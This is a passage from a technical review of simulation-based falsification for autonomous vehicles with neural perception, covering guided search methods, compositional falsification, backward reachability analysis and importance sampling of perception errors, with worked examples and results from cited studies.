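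**The cross-entropy method** draws more tests from the ranges that have given the lowest robustness values, on the assumption that failures lie near other low values. VerifAI divides the range of each parameter into equal buckets. Viswanadha and colleagues found that this method tends to cluster its tests, so they added a sampler that treats each bucket as a slot machine with an unknown payout. After t tests, the sampler gives bucket j the score

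μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j),

where μ_j is the share of tests in the bucket that failed and T_j is the number of times it has drawn from that bucket. It then draws from the bucket with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 tests one bucket has had 40 draws and 10 failures, and another has had five draws and no failures. The first scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73 and the second scores 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the next test comes from the second, which the search has barely explored.

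**Bayesian optimisation** fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the robustness value at untested points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then tests a point where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how similar the results of nearby tests should be. If the real results change more abruptly than the kernel allows, the predictions are poor. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) adds that the method works poorly with many parameters.

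**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of scenes, selects those closest to failure, combines pairs of them and makes random changes. It can handle discrete parameters, but it assumes that combining or slightly changing promising scenes is likely to produce other promising scenes. It can also need many tests. The default settings of *PerturbationDrive* allow up to 7,500 evaluations, which would take more than five days at one minute each.

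Researchers call some of these methods active and others passive, but they apply the labels differently. Dreossi and colleagues call the cross-entropy method active because it uses earlier results, while Elimelech and colleagues call it passive because it doesn't build a model of how the inputs affect robustness.

**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the most likely failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the parameters p and inputs i with the highest probability Pr(p, i) among those whose run violates the specification. The search treats a test as a series of decisions in which an adversary chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a missed detection or a swerve by another vehicle. An algorithm such as reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which choices earn the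 most reward, looks for likely disturbances that end in failure.

For the previous section's detector with persistent misses, five misses starting at the critical moment have a probability of 0.0066 and bring the car just into contact with the obstacle. Ten misses have a probability of 0.0039 and a robustness value of −5. A search for the lowest robustness value would select the ten misses, while adaptive stress testing would select the five.

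The method requires a probability for every disturbance, and a wrong probability can change which failure the search ranks highest. If the engineer wrongly assumed that misses were independent, five in a row would get such a low probability that the search would probably return a different failure.

Sitorus and colleagues applied the method to ships. A reinforcement-learning agent steered several vessels towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and the reward discouraged abrupt changes of course to keep the encounters realistic. The trained agent remained effective when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. Engineers who reuse such an agent could need fewer simulations to test successive versions of the same software.

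### One round of cross-entropy by hand

Suppose the braking car's search varies two parameters: the time of day, in four three-hour buckets, and the sky, which is clear, partly cloudy or overcast. The search draws its first ten tests from a uniform distribution. The results in this example are invented.

| Test | Time | Sky | Robustness value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:10 am | Clear | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8:20 am | Overcast | 4.6 |
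| 3 | 9:40 am | Partly cloudy | 4.4 |
| 4 | 10:50 am | Clear | 4.1 |
| 5 | 11:30 am | Overcast | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1:00 pm | Clear | 4.2 |
| 7 | 2:10 pm | Partly cloudy | 3.9 |
| 8 | 3:30 pm | Overcast | 4.7 |
| 9 | 4:40 pm | Clear | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5:20 pm | Partly cloudy | 2.1 |

No test has failed yet. A common form of the method selects a fixed fraction of the tests, those with the lowest values. Here it selects tests 1, 9 and 10. It then moves each bucket's sampling probability towards that bucket's share of the selected tests. In this example, the new probability is the average of the old probability and that share.

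| Bucket | Old probability | Share of the lowest three | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 am | 25% | 1/3 | 29% |
| 9 am–noon | 25% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Noon–3 pm | 25% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 3–6 pm | 25% | 2/3 | 46% |
| Clear | 33% | 2/3 | 50% |
| Partly cloudy | 33% | 1/3 | 33% |
| Overcast | 33% | 0 | 17% |

The chance that the next test takes place after 3 pm under a clear sky rises from 8% to 23%. If a low sun in a clear sky blinds the camera, the second round is much more likely than the first to find a failure.

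Averaging with the old probabilities keeps every bucket's probability above zero. Without it, the three lowest tests would reduce the chance of any test between 9 am and 3 pm to zero, and the search could never find a failure caused by, say, midday glare on a wet road.

The method also updates the probabilities for time of day and sky condition separately. If the car failed only on clear afternoons and overcast mornings, the search would raise the probabilities of clear skies, overcast skies, mornings and afternoons. It would waste half of its extra tests on overcast afternoons and clear mornings.

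### Why perception makes guidance difficult

The robustness values in the example fall gradually as the sun gets lower, which is what a guided search needs. A neural network may respond much more abruptly. Suppose it detects the obstacle in every frame while the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon, but with the sun any lower, it misses the obstacle for ten frames at the critical moment. The robustness value is then 5.0 on one side of the threshold and −5.0 on the other. If the first ten tests all have the sun above 10 degrees, they all score 5.0, and a sampler cannot use the scores to rank them by how close they came to failure. Until a test crosses the threshold, a guided search does no better than a random one.

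The controller can also keep warning signs from showing up in the robustness value. Misses that end before the car needs to brake don't change the value, so a network that misses the obstacle in a hundred early frames gets the same value as one that never misses it, though the first network may be much closer to causing a crash.

A search also loses information when it reduces a whole run to one number. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, 2025) presents Foresee, a method that looks for near misses within simulated drives and then varies the conditions around those moments. In experiments with 34,416 simulations and more than 609 failures, it uncovered up to 6.74% additional failures. That was 38% more than with an existing predictor of misbehaviour, and 129% more than with random risk scores. But Foresee can use a near miss only if it shows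 in the vehicle's behaviour, and a network that fails abruptly may not cause one beforehand.

### Does a guided search beat a random one?

Elimelech and colleagues counted how many tests several methods needed to make a simulated car hit one of three obstacles on a winding track. A neural network steered the car directly from its sensor images, so this system had no conventional controller. Each count is the average of 20 searches.

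| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 84 | 182 | 240 |
| Evolutionary | 96 | 193 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 |
| Meta-planning (simplified version) | 57 | 96 | 110 |

Evolutionary search needed more tests than random sampling on two of the three tracks. Bayesian optimisation needed about a third fewer on all three, but only after Elimelech and colleagues used their knowledge of the track to describe the obstacles' positions in a form the method could handle. Their own method, meta-planning, did best.

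The random results imply that between 0.4% and 1.2% of the scenes caused a crash. Random sampling finds such common failures fairly quickly, so the comparison can't show how much guidance would help if only one scene in a million failed. Failures are even more common in some systems. For instance, Seshia and colleagues report that 45% of about 4,000 simulated runs in the TaxiNet study violated the specification.

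A fair comparison also has to count failures in the same way for every method. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which a reinforcement-learning method called MORLOT had beaten random testing. Both methods controlled the car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather, and tried to make a neural driving system called TransFuser break one of six requirements. The replication revealed that the original study had counted a collision in the random tests only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. MORLOT's tests also counted collisions that the simulator's sensors detected. Giamattei and colleagues gave each method 20 sessions of four hours on each of three routes:

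| Route | Violations per session, MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on for both methods, the difference in the share of requirements violated was not statistically significant. MORLOT keeps a table of situations, each described by 19 variables, most of them continuous, so the same situation almost never recurred and MORLOT had little to learn from. It also spent much of its time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects such as signs, because the reward for getting close to them was high, but the car never hit one.

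Giamattei and colleagues then tried deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to generalise between similar situations. Its single goal was to make the tested car hit the car ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. The reward grew as the two cars got closer, and on the left turn the method learned to bring them close without a collision. A search guided by a robustness value based on distance can fail in the same way.

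Viswanadha and colleagues gave each sampler 30 minutes on each of seven scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. Their slot-machine sampler found more counterexamples than the Halton sequence and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its tests were more varied than cross-entropy's. In a harder test, a car had to keep at least 5 m away from each of five others at a junction, and the search looked for a run that violated all five requirements. Cross-entropy found no such run using a single score for all five requirements, while the slot-machine sampler found some using a score for each requirement and an order of priority. Because both the sampler and the scoring changed, the result doesn't show which made the difference.

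A guided search can find the same failure repeatedly, so the number of counterexamples is an imperfect measure. *Dynasto* (2026) counts distinct failure patterns instead. It trains another vehicle to provoke failures while behaving plausibly, then uses evolutionary search to vary the starting conditions. In tests on two driving systems in the HighwayEnv simulator, it found over 22% more patterns than the methods it was compared with.

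Guidance therefore helps when failures are rare and the score changes gradually as scenarios get closer to failure. An engineer who doesn't know whether both conditions hold can start with a random sample, which also gives an estimate of how often the system fails under the scenario's distribution.

### Scenarios from descriptions, reports and learned models

An engineer has to write a Scenic program before the search can start, and the search tries only scenarios that the program allows. Recent tools automate more of this work.

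*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard language that describes what must happen in a scenario but not how. An overtaking scenario, for example, might require one car to start 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, move to its left, and finish 5 to 10 m ahead of it in the original lane. RoadLogic translates the description into logical rules. A solver finds a rough plan that satisfies them, and a motion planner turns the plan into realistic driving. A monitor then checks the simulated run against the description and rejects it if it doesn't match.

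Bartocci and colleagues used the basic version of RoadLogic to generate 70 simulations of seven scenarios. All 70 matched their descriptions, but simulations from the same description were very similar because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. When the researchers drew the starting distances and other parameters at random, the simulations varied more, but some didn't match the description and others timed out. They did not test whether the scenarios expose failures.

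In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta generate scenarios with a model checker, a program that searches the possible runs of a simplified model. For each combination of events they want to cover, they have the checker try to prove that it can't happen. If it can, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events in which the combination occurs. A sampler then fills in the details, such as an exact time between 4 pm and 10 pm for "dusk". VIVAS also checks whether the intended events occurred in the final simulation. Without this check, a system could pass a test of its response to a sudden lane change even if no car changed lanes.

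Accident reports are another source of scenarios. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to process autonomous-vehicle accident reports collected by the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The model extracts the road users, their positions relative to the vehicle and the order of their actions. The tool matches these to a suitable stretch of road on a map, writes a scenario file, and creates variants by changing the weather or the road users' behaviour, paths and physical properties.

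Txt2Sce generated 4,373 scenario files from 33 accident reports, and these files revealed 1,788 unexpected behaviours in the driving platform Autoware. The files form trees in which each scenario adds one element to its parent. If Autoware handles the parent but not the child, the added element is the likely trigger. Ji and colleagues used these comparisons to trace some of the behaviours to specific defects in Autoware's code. The 1,788 cases include clumsy and jerky driving as well as safety problems, and many may share a cause. Accident reports may also be a poor source for finding perception failures, because a report can describe how two vehicles collided without mentioning the glare that hid one of them from a camera.

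Learned models can also produce the sensor data. Some reconstruct a street from recorded camera and lidar data and render it from new positions, so a simulated car can leave the path of the original drive. Others generate images from a description of the scene, like the small network that Katz and colleagues used in place of an aircraft's camera. Such images can look more realistic than conventional computer graphics, but the model may blur or distort an obstacle. If the perception network misses the obstacle as a result, the search has found a spurious failure, which engineers can rule out only by checking the image against real data.

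### Finding failures with fewer simulations

The meta-planning method of Elimelech and colleagues saves time by reusing parts of earlier simulations. It builds a tree in which each node holds a scene and the run it produced. To extend the tree, the method usually picks a node whose run came close to failure, but sometimes picks one to explore a new area. It then replaces or moves some of the obstacles in that scene. If the change affects only the later part of the track, the simulator keeps the earlier part of the run and continues from there. On the long track, the simplified version needed 46% as many tests as random sampling, but only about 35% as much simulated driving.

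This saving is possible only if the simulator can restart partway through a run and the change to the scenario doesn't affect the beginning. Moving a distant obstacle leaves the beginning the same, but changing the time of day alters every image from the start, so the simulator has to run the whole drive again.

Kötz and colleagues replace most of the simulations with a learned model. Their method runs the system once, trains a neural network to predict how it moves, and converts the network into an explicit formula. An optimiser then uses the formula to calculate inputs that should violate the specification, and the method runs the original system on those inputs to check whether they do. If they don't, the method adds the new run to its data and repeats the process.

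In a test on a magnet that a neural-network controller holds above a coil, the method had at most ten rounds to find a counterexample to each specification. For two specifications, it found one within four rounds in every attempt. For a third, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and needed 4.8 runs on average. Overall, it needed about as many runs as the tools in a 2024 competition, or fewer.

The magnet moves smoothly, and the system has no camera. To apply the method to the braking car, the formula would also have to predict the network's distance estimate in each frame, including the sudden change when the sun drops below 10 degrees. A formula fitted to a few runs with a higher sun would not predict that change.

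## How can the search be narrowed to perception mistakes that matter?

A search wastes a simulation whenever the network's mistakes could not have changed the outcome. Suppose the braking car also has a radar that reliably detects any obstacle within 30 m. The camera then makes a difference only at certain speeds:

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Gap left with a perfect camera (m) | Gap left with a blind camera (m) | Does the camera matter? |
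|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 11.3 | No, the car stops either way |
| 20 | 33.3 | 5.0 | −3.3 | Yes |
| 22 | 40.3 | −2.0 | −10.3 | No, the car crashes either way |

Below about 19 m/s the radar alone is enough, and above 21.4 m/s braking at 38.3 m, as the rule requires, is too late even with perfect perception. If the search covers approach speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, only about 8% of that range is worth testing with images. An engineer can work this out without rendering images, because both calculations replace the network with a fixed answer.

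### Compositional falsification

In 2017 Dreossi and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, compositional falsification. It analyses the network and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results:

1. Simulate the system from many starting conditions with perfect perception, and record which conditions satisfy the specification.
2. Do the same with perception that is always wrong.
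3. Keep the conditions that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate images that match those conditions, and look for ones that the network gets wrong.
5. Run the full system, with the real network, on the conditions that produced those images. Any run that violates the specification is a counterexample. If there are none, revise the region and return to step 4.

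Step 1 also finds the conditions that lead to failure no matter how good the network is. The method reports these as counterexamples without needing to search for images that cause perception errors.

Step 4 runs only the network, so each test takes much less computing time than a simulated drive. Dreossi and colleagues varied three properties of a road scene instead of individual pixels: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to map where the network fails. On 300 new pictures, the map's predictions differed from the actual results 8.7% of the time for one network and 17.3% for another. The map helps choose where to look, and the full simulation in step 5 gives the final result.

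The method narrows the search most when the system has a second way to stay safe. Without its radar, the braking car would never brake if its camera were always wrong, so the region of uncertainty would contain every condition in which perfect perception avoids a crash.

### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the distance to a stationary car from 0 to 60 m. The camera matters only beyond the radar's 30 m range, so they could immediately rule out the shorter half of the distances.

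The first classifier, AlexNet, usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues therefore placed a car there in a dim image and ran the full system from several points in the region.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Classifier's answer | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Wrong | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Wrong | −23.86 |
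| 31 | 56 | Wrong | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | Wrong | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | Wrong | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | Wrong | 7.67 |
| 27 | 45 | Right, with the car moved sideways | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Right, with the car moved sideways | 12.41 |

The last two rows are a check on the cause of the crashes. They have the same speed and distance as two of the crashes, but the car is in a new position, where the classifier recognises it and the system stops in time.

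Three of the misread pictures did no harm. The always-wrong analysis assumes that the classifier misses the car in every picture, but a real classifier may recognise it later in the approach. A mistake inside the region is therefore only a candidate until step 5 confirms it. The robustness value also changes abruptly. At 25 mph, starting 5 m closer lowers it from 7.67 to −24.60, so a search guided by these values would have little sign that a failure was near.

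The second classifier, Inception-v3, made fewer mistakes. One isolated error corresponded to the 4.88 m start mentioned earlier, where the radar governs, so it did not change which speeds led to a crash.

A later version of the paper adds the example of a car that uses only a camera to detect cows and brake for them. Its network classified 95% of validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues skipped the analyses that assume a perfect or an always-wrong network and searched directly for misclassified images. Most of those they simulated led to a collision, as one would expect in a car with no radar to fall back on. They did not compare the number of simulations in either study with the number an ordinary search would need, so a reduction is plausible but unmeasured.

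### What has changed since 2017

AlexNet and Inception-v3 were trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and give one label to a whole picture. Current driving systems use detectors that also locate each object, so the two networks' particular mistakes are of little interest now.

The pictures are also dated. Dreossi and colleagues pasted a car onto a photograph of a desert road and chose by hand how the picture's distance setting depends on the simulated distance. In every case they report, the setting is the simulated distance divided by 200 m. If a car pasted in at "40 m" looks larger or smaller than it would to a real camera at that distance, the search tests the wrong image.

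A driving simulator renders the image directly from the state, so the link between them doesn't have to be made by hand. Newer tools build the scene from recorded drives. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested two driving systems on real and rendered images from 14 recorded sequences and found that their planned paths were about equally accurate on both kinds of image. *AETHER* (2026) reconstructs both camera and lidar data. It notes that reconstructions get worse farther from the recorded path, and it uses a "trust region" to limit how far it extrapolates. For proofs on small control tasks, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead writes the link as explicit rotations and shifts of each object in the image.

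With a good simulator, engineers can also find perception errors first and then check whether they matter. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) compares the obstacles that the Apollo driving platform perceives with those actually present. It selected some of 300 simulations and continued them to 45 seconds. Some ended in collisions with pedestrians, and one ended in an unnecessary stop. Both perception and planning contributed to the collisions. This approach needs no always-wrong model, but it runs simulations on errors that could never have mattered.

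### Working backwards from the failure

Engineers can also start from the failure and calculate which states lead to it. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, compute a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the system fails within a given time. Their method has four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the possible states. At each grid point, render the camera image, run the network and record the controller's command.
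2. Give each state x a score l(x), its distance from failure. For a taxiing aircraft, this is the distance to the edge of the runway, and it is negative off the runway.
3. Work backwards from the end of the time period. The value of a state is the lower of its own score and the value of the state that comes next.
4. Collect the states whose value is zero or less. These form the tube, and the images rendered there are the ones to examine.

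In discrete form, step 3 is

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) },

where x′ is the state that the recorded command leads to after a short time Δt. Chakraborty and Bansal solve the continuous version, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The result is the robustness value of the specification "always stay out of the failure states", calculated for every starting state at once.

The backward method renders fewer images because it renders one per grid point and reuses it for all the runs that pass nearby. An ordinary simulation renders a new image at every moment of every run, even if an earlier run passed through the same state.

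The first case study was TaxiNet, with the same kind of steering rule as in the study by Katz and colleagues. The aircraft moved at 5 m/s and failed if it strayed 10 m from the centreline. Its state had three variables (sideways offset, distance along the runway and heading), and a grid with 101 points per variable gave about a million images. The analysis took 6.5 hours, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that simulating a run from every grid point, at 6 seconds a run, would take about 67.5 days.

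They also computed the tube for an ideal network that always returns the true state. Any state in the real system's tube but not in the ideal one is a failure due to perception, so the comparison serves the same purpose as the perfect-perception run in compositional falsification. It does not need an always-wrong run, because the real network's output is already known at every grid point.

One part of the real tube was unexpectedly large in the morning. When the aircraft started there, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from there at night, when the marking was too dark to see, but in other places the darkness hid the centreline and caused new failures.

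Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to hit the marking failure once. At 6 seconds each, that is about 15 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the tube. Random testing is therefore quicker for finding a single failure of this kind, but the tube maps all the failures at the resolution of the grid, so an engineer can see where they cluster and compare morning with night.

In the second study, a wheeled robot navigated an office using a colour camera. Its state had five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The grid had about 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Simulating every starting state would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, ignored a glass door and steered into one particular wall. When Chakraborty and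 Bansal recoloured that wall to match another, the network produced a path that avoided it.

### The limit on state variables

Each new state variable multiplies the size of the grid. Adding a sixth variable with 21 points would increase the office robot's rendering and network queries from six days to 126, and a seventh with as many points would increase them to more than seven years. A grid is infeasible for a road scene with several moving vehicles, because each vehicle adds variables for its position and speed.

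A coarser grid takes less computation but can miss failures. In the taxiing study, neighbouring points were 0.22 m apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it. If the network misread images only from a small area between these points, the calculation would not include the mistake.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network that learns the value V from about a million sampled states. For TaxiNet, they added time of day (morning, evening or night) and cloud cover (clear or overcast) to the three state variables. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 hours on a grid and about 70 days by exhaustive simulation.

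That is a modest gain over the grid, and most of the 15 hours still went to rendering images and running the perception network. Chakraborty and colleagues expect a larger gain with more variables, but they didn't test this. They also had to train a separate value network for each of five runways, because training one network for all five was unstable. Since the value is now a learned approximation, the edges of the tube may be wrong in places.

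Both versions assume that the current state and environment determine the image, and that the image determines the command. Many driving systems track objects over several frames, so their output also depends on earlier images. For these systems, the state would have to include the tracker's memory, which adds many more variables.

### When "always wrong" is not the worst case

Compositional falsification discards every condition that is safe when perception is always wrong. This is justified only if no other pattern of mistakes could do more harm. The assumption holds for a yes-or-no detector in a car that brakes on a yes, because each correct answer can only make the car brake earlier. It can fail even for a yes-or-no detector if the car swerves. If the detector detects the obstacle, misses it and then detects it again, the car might end up halfway between two lanes, whereas it would have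 stayed in its lane if the detector had missed the obstacle every time.

An error in a numerical estimate has a size and a direction. The braking car is in danger only if the network overestimates the distance, and assuming an always-wrong network that underestimates it would make the car look safer than it is. The worst case is the largest overestimate the network could plausibly make. If the overestimate had no limit, the car would never brake in response to the camera, and the analysis would be as pessimistic as before.

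In other systems, the dangerous direction of error changes with the state. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a controller that balances a pendulum using camera images. When the pendulum leans at +0.2 radians, an error of +0.2 doubles the apparent lean, and the controller still pushes the right way. An error of −0.2 makes the pendulum look upright, so the controller does nothing. When the pendulum leans the other way, the positive error is the dangerous one.

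Corso and colleagues therefore compare the worst error in each state s with no error at all:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0).

Here ρ(s, ε) is the risk of making error ε now, given an assumed model of the errors that follow. The weight w is low where the system is safe anyway or failure is inevitable, and high where safety depends on an accurate estimate, so it is a graded version of the region of uncertainty. Corso and colleagues credit Dreossi and colleagues for the idea of separating the two analyses.

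They used the weights to choose training images for a network that detects other aircraft. In 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have been near mid-air collisions without evasive action, the new network had 33% fewer near collisions than one trained on evenly spread images. Also penalising risky errors during training increased the reduction to 37%. These results support concentrating on the states selected using w, though the detector in this test gave only a yes-or-no answer. The method also excludes perception that combines information over time.

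Searching for errors in a tracked object is harder still, because they can involve its type, position, size and timing. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) search for the scenario and the harmful error together. They replaced the output of the obstacle detector in Pylot, an open-source driving system, with output chosen by the search. The car had to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front.

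Each false obstacle had 11 parameters: its type, when it appeared and disappeared, and the four edges of its box in the image at each of those times. With up to two obstacles and seven scenario parameters, the search had 29 dimensions. In early trials, the search could place each box freely at every moment, and the obstacles jumped about at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore made each box move in a straight line.

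Their method evolves one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs, and scores each member by how well it does with partners from the other population. It looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, which they define as the places where 10% of similar combinations are unsafe. Each search had 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each. The table gives the average number of clearly different combinations found near the boundary in ten searches, using four definitions of "near":

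| Largest allowed distance from the boundary | Random | Standard evolutionary | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

Random search found almost nothing under the stricter definitions, but the scoring method puts it at a disadvantage. The scoring method estimates how close a combination is to the boundary from the results of many similar combinations, and random tests are rarely similar to one another. The comparison between the two evolutionary methods is fairer. The one with two populations did better under every definition except the strictest.

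This search may find errors that no real detector would make. Sharifi and colleagues accept this because they want a monitor that works with any detector, and guarding against impossible errors does the monitor no harm. An engineer testing one particular system still has to find an image that produces the error. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) restricts the search to plausible errors by learning from a real detector's mistakes. The worst errors it found raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

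There is also less reason to discard a condition when the worst perception error has to be found by search. The braking car's detector outputs only yes or no, so a single run from a given start, with the detector always wrong, shows whether the camera can cause a crash in that simulation. If perception instead estimates a distance or tracks an object, the search may miss the most harmful error and mark the condition as safe, which would exclude a real failure from all later tests.

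## Can perception errors be simulated without simulating images?

The controller receives a simple description of the scene, such as "car ahead, 39 m", rather than the camera image. A simulator can therefore run the closed loop without images by generating that description directly. To do this, it uses a perception error model, which takes the true state of the world and returns an estimate with the kind of mistakes that a real sensor and network make.

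### Learning a detector's mistakes from real images

Engineers usually build such a model in four steps:

1. Run the real detector on real images in which people have labelled every object.
2. Pair each labelled object with the closest detection, and record whether the detector found the object and, in some models, how far off it was.
3. Fit a model that predicts this result from facts about the object, such as its type, its position and how much of it is hidden.
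4. In the simulator, give the model the same facts at every time step and pass its answer to the controller.

Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that the simulation doesn't need realistic images, provided that the stand-in for the detector fails in the same situations as the real one. They require f(s) = f̂(g(s)) for every state s, where f is the real detector's probability of detecting the obstacle, f̂ is the stand-in's, and g(s) is a short list of relevant facts about the state. The stand-in also saves computation, because rendering images and running a network on them makes a simulation take about ten times as much.

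Their detector was YOLO-V3, a neural network trained on KITTI, a collection of real traffic images. They paired its detections with 37,498 labelled obstacles. They then trained a small second network to predict whether YOLO would detect an obstacle from 14 variables describing the obstacle's category, position, rotation and visibility.

The second network predicted YOLO's detections moderately well. Given one obstacle that YOLO detected and one that it missed, the network assigned the higher detection probability to the detected one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (Zhu and Feng, 2025) measured a lidar stand-in the same way. It scored 94% on data from the CARLA simulator but 86% on real data from nuScenes. Real misses probably depend on more than a short list of facts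 can capture, so a stand-in checked only against simulated data may seem more accurate than it is.

### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Innes and Ramamoorthy put their stand-in into a simulated car that follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind. The car in front stops abruptly. The following car makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle within 10 m. A run counts as a crash if the measured gap falls below 2 m. Each run has 100 time steps of 0.05 s.

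The obvious way to estimate the crash probability μ is to run N simulations and count the crashes. The relative error of that estimate is about 1/√(Nμ), so measuring a one-in-a-million event to within 1% would take ten billion runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer. It draws the detector's mistakes from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which crashes are common, and then corrects for having done so:

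μ̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[run i crashes] × p(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is the i-th run, p(τᵢ) is its probability under the error model, and q(τᵢ) is its probability under the proposal.

The braking car from earlier sections crashes if it misses the obstacle in five given frames. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the crash probability is 10⁻¹⁰. Under a proposal distribution with a 50% miss probability in those frames, one run in 32 ends in a crash. Each of these crashes gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the weight by 1/32 gives the correct probability, 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating it this way takes a few hundred runs instead of many billions.

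In that example it is obvious which frames matter. Innes and Ramamoorthy's method has to learn this, and it does so with a version of the cross-entropy method that changes the detector's mistakes instead of the scene:

1. Start with a proposal that imitates the error model.
2. Run 100 simulations and rank them by robustness value.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst few runs meet, at most about 5%. Once enough runs crash, use the real crash threshold.
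4. Adjust the proposal to make the selected runs more likely, giving more weight to runs that are probable under the error model.
5. Repeat for ten stages, then run 100 final simulations and compute the estimate from those.

Without the temporary threshold, the first stages would contain no crashes and there would be nothing to train the proposal on. The weights in step 4 are products of up to 100 ratios, so a single run can outweigh all the others. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raise each weight to the power 0.1 during training, which reduces a factor of 10²⁰ between two weights to a factor of 100. The final estimate uses the original weights.

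The experiments compared this adaptive sampler with plain sampling and with a naive proposal in which the obstacle is detected 50% of the time at every distance. The figures are averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampler | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Naive | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
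| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

### How far to trust 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

All these samplers estimate the same quantity from the same error model, yet the naive and adaptive estimates differ by a factor of at least 10²⁹. The naive sampler crashes more often, but it also misses the obstacle in dozens of frames where a miss makes no difference, and each of those misses makes the run less probable. In the 100-run test, its typical crash was about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than the adaptive sampler's.

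The standard error does not reveal this problem. For the naive sampler's 100 runs, it is only 18% of the estimate, because it reflects only the spread among the runs the sampler drew, which did not include the more likely crashes. With ten times as many runs, the estimate rose by a factor of about 18,000.

The adaptive estimate has better support. Innes and Ramamoorthy repeated the search with two other definitions of the robustness value, and all three estimates lay between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the three searches used the same kind of proposal, which depends only on the distance between the cars, so they could all have missed the same more likely crash. An importance sampler that misses the most likely crashes tends to give too low an estimate. The true value is unknown because computing it by plain sampling would take far too many runs.

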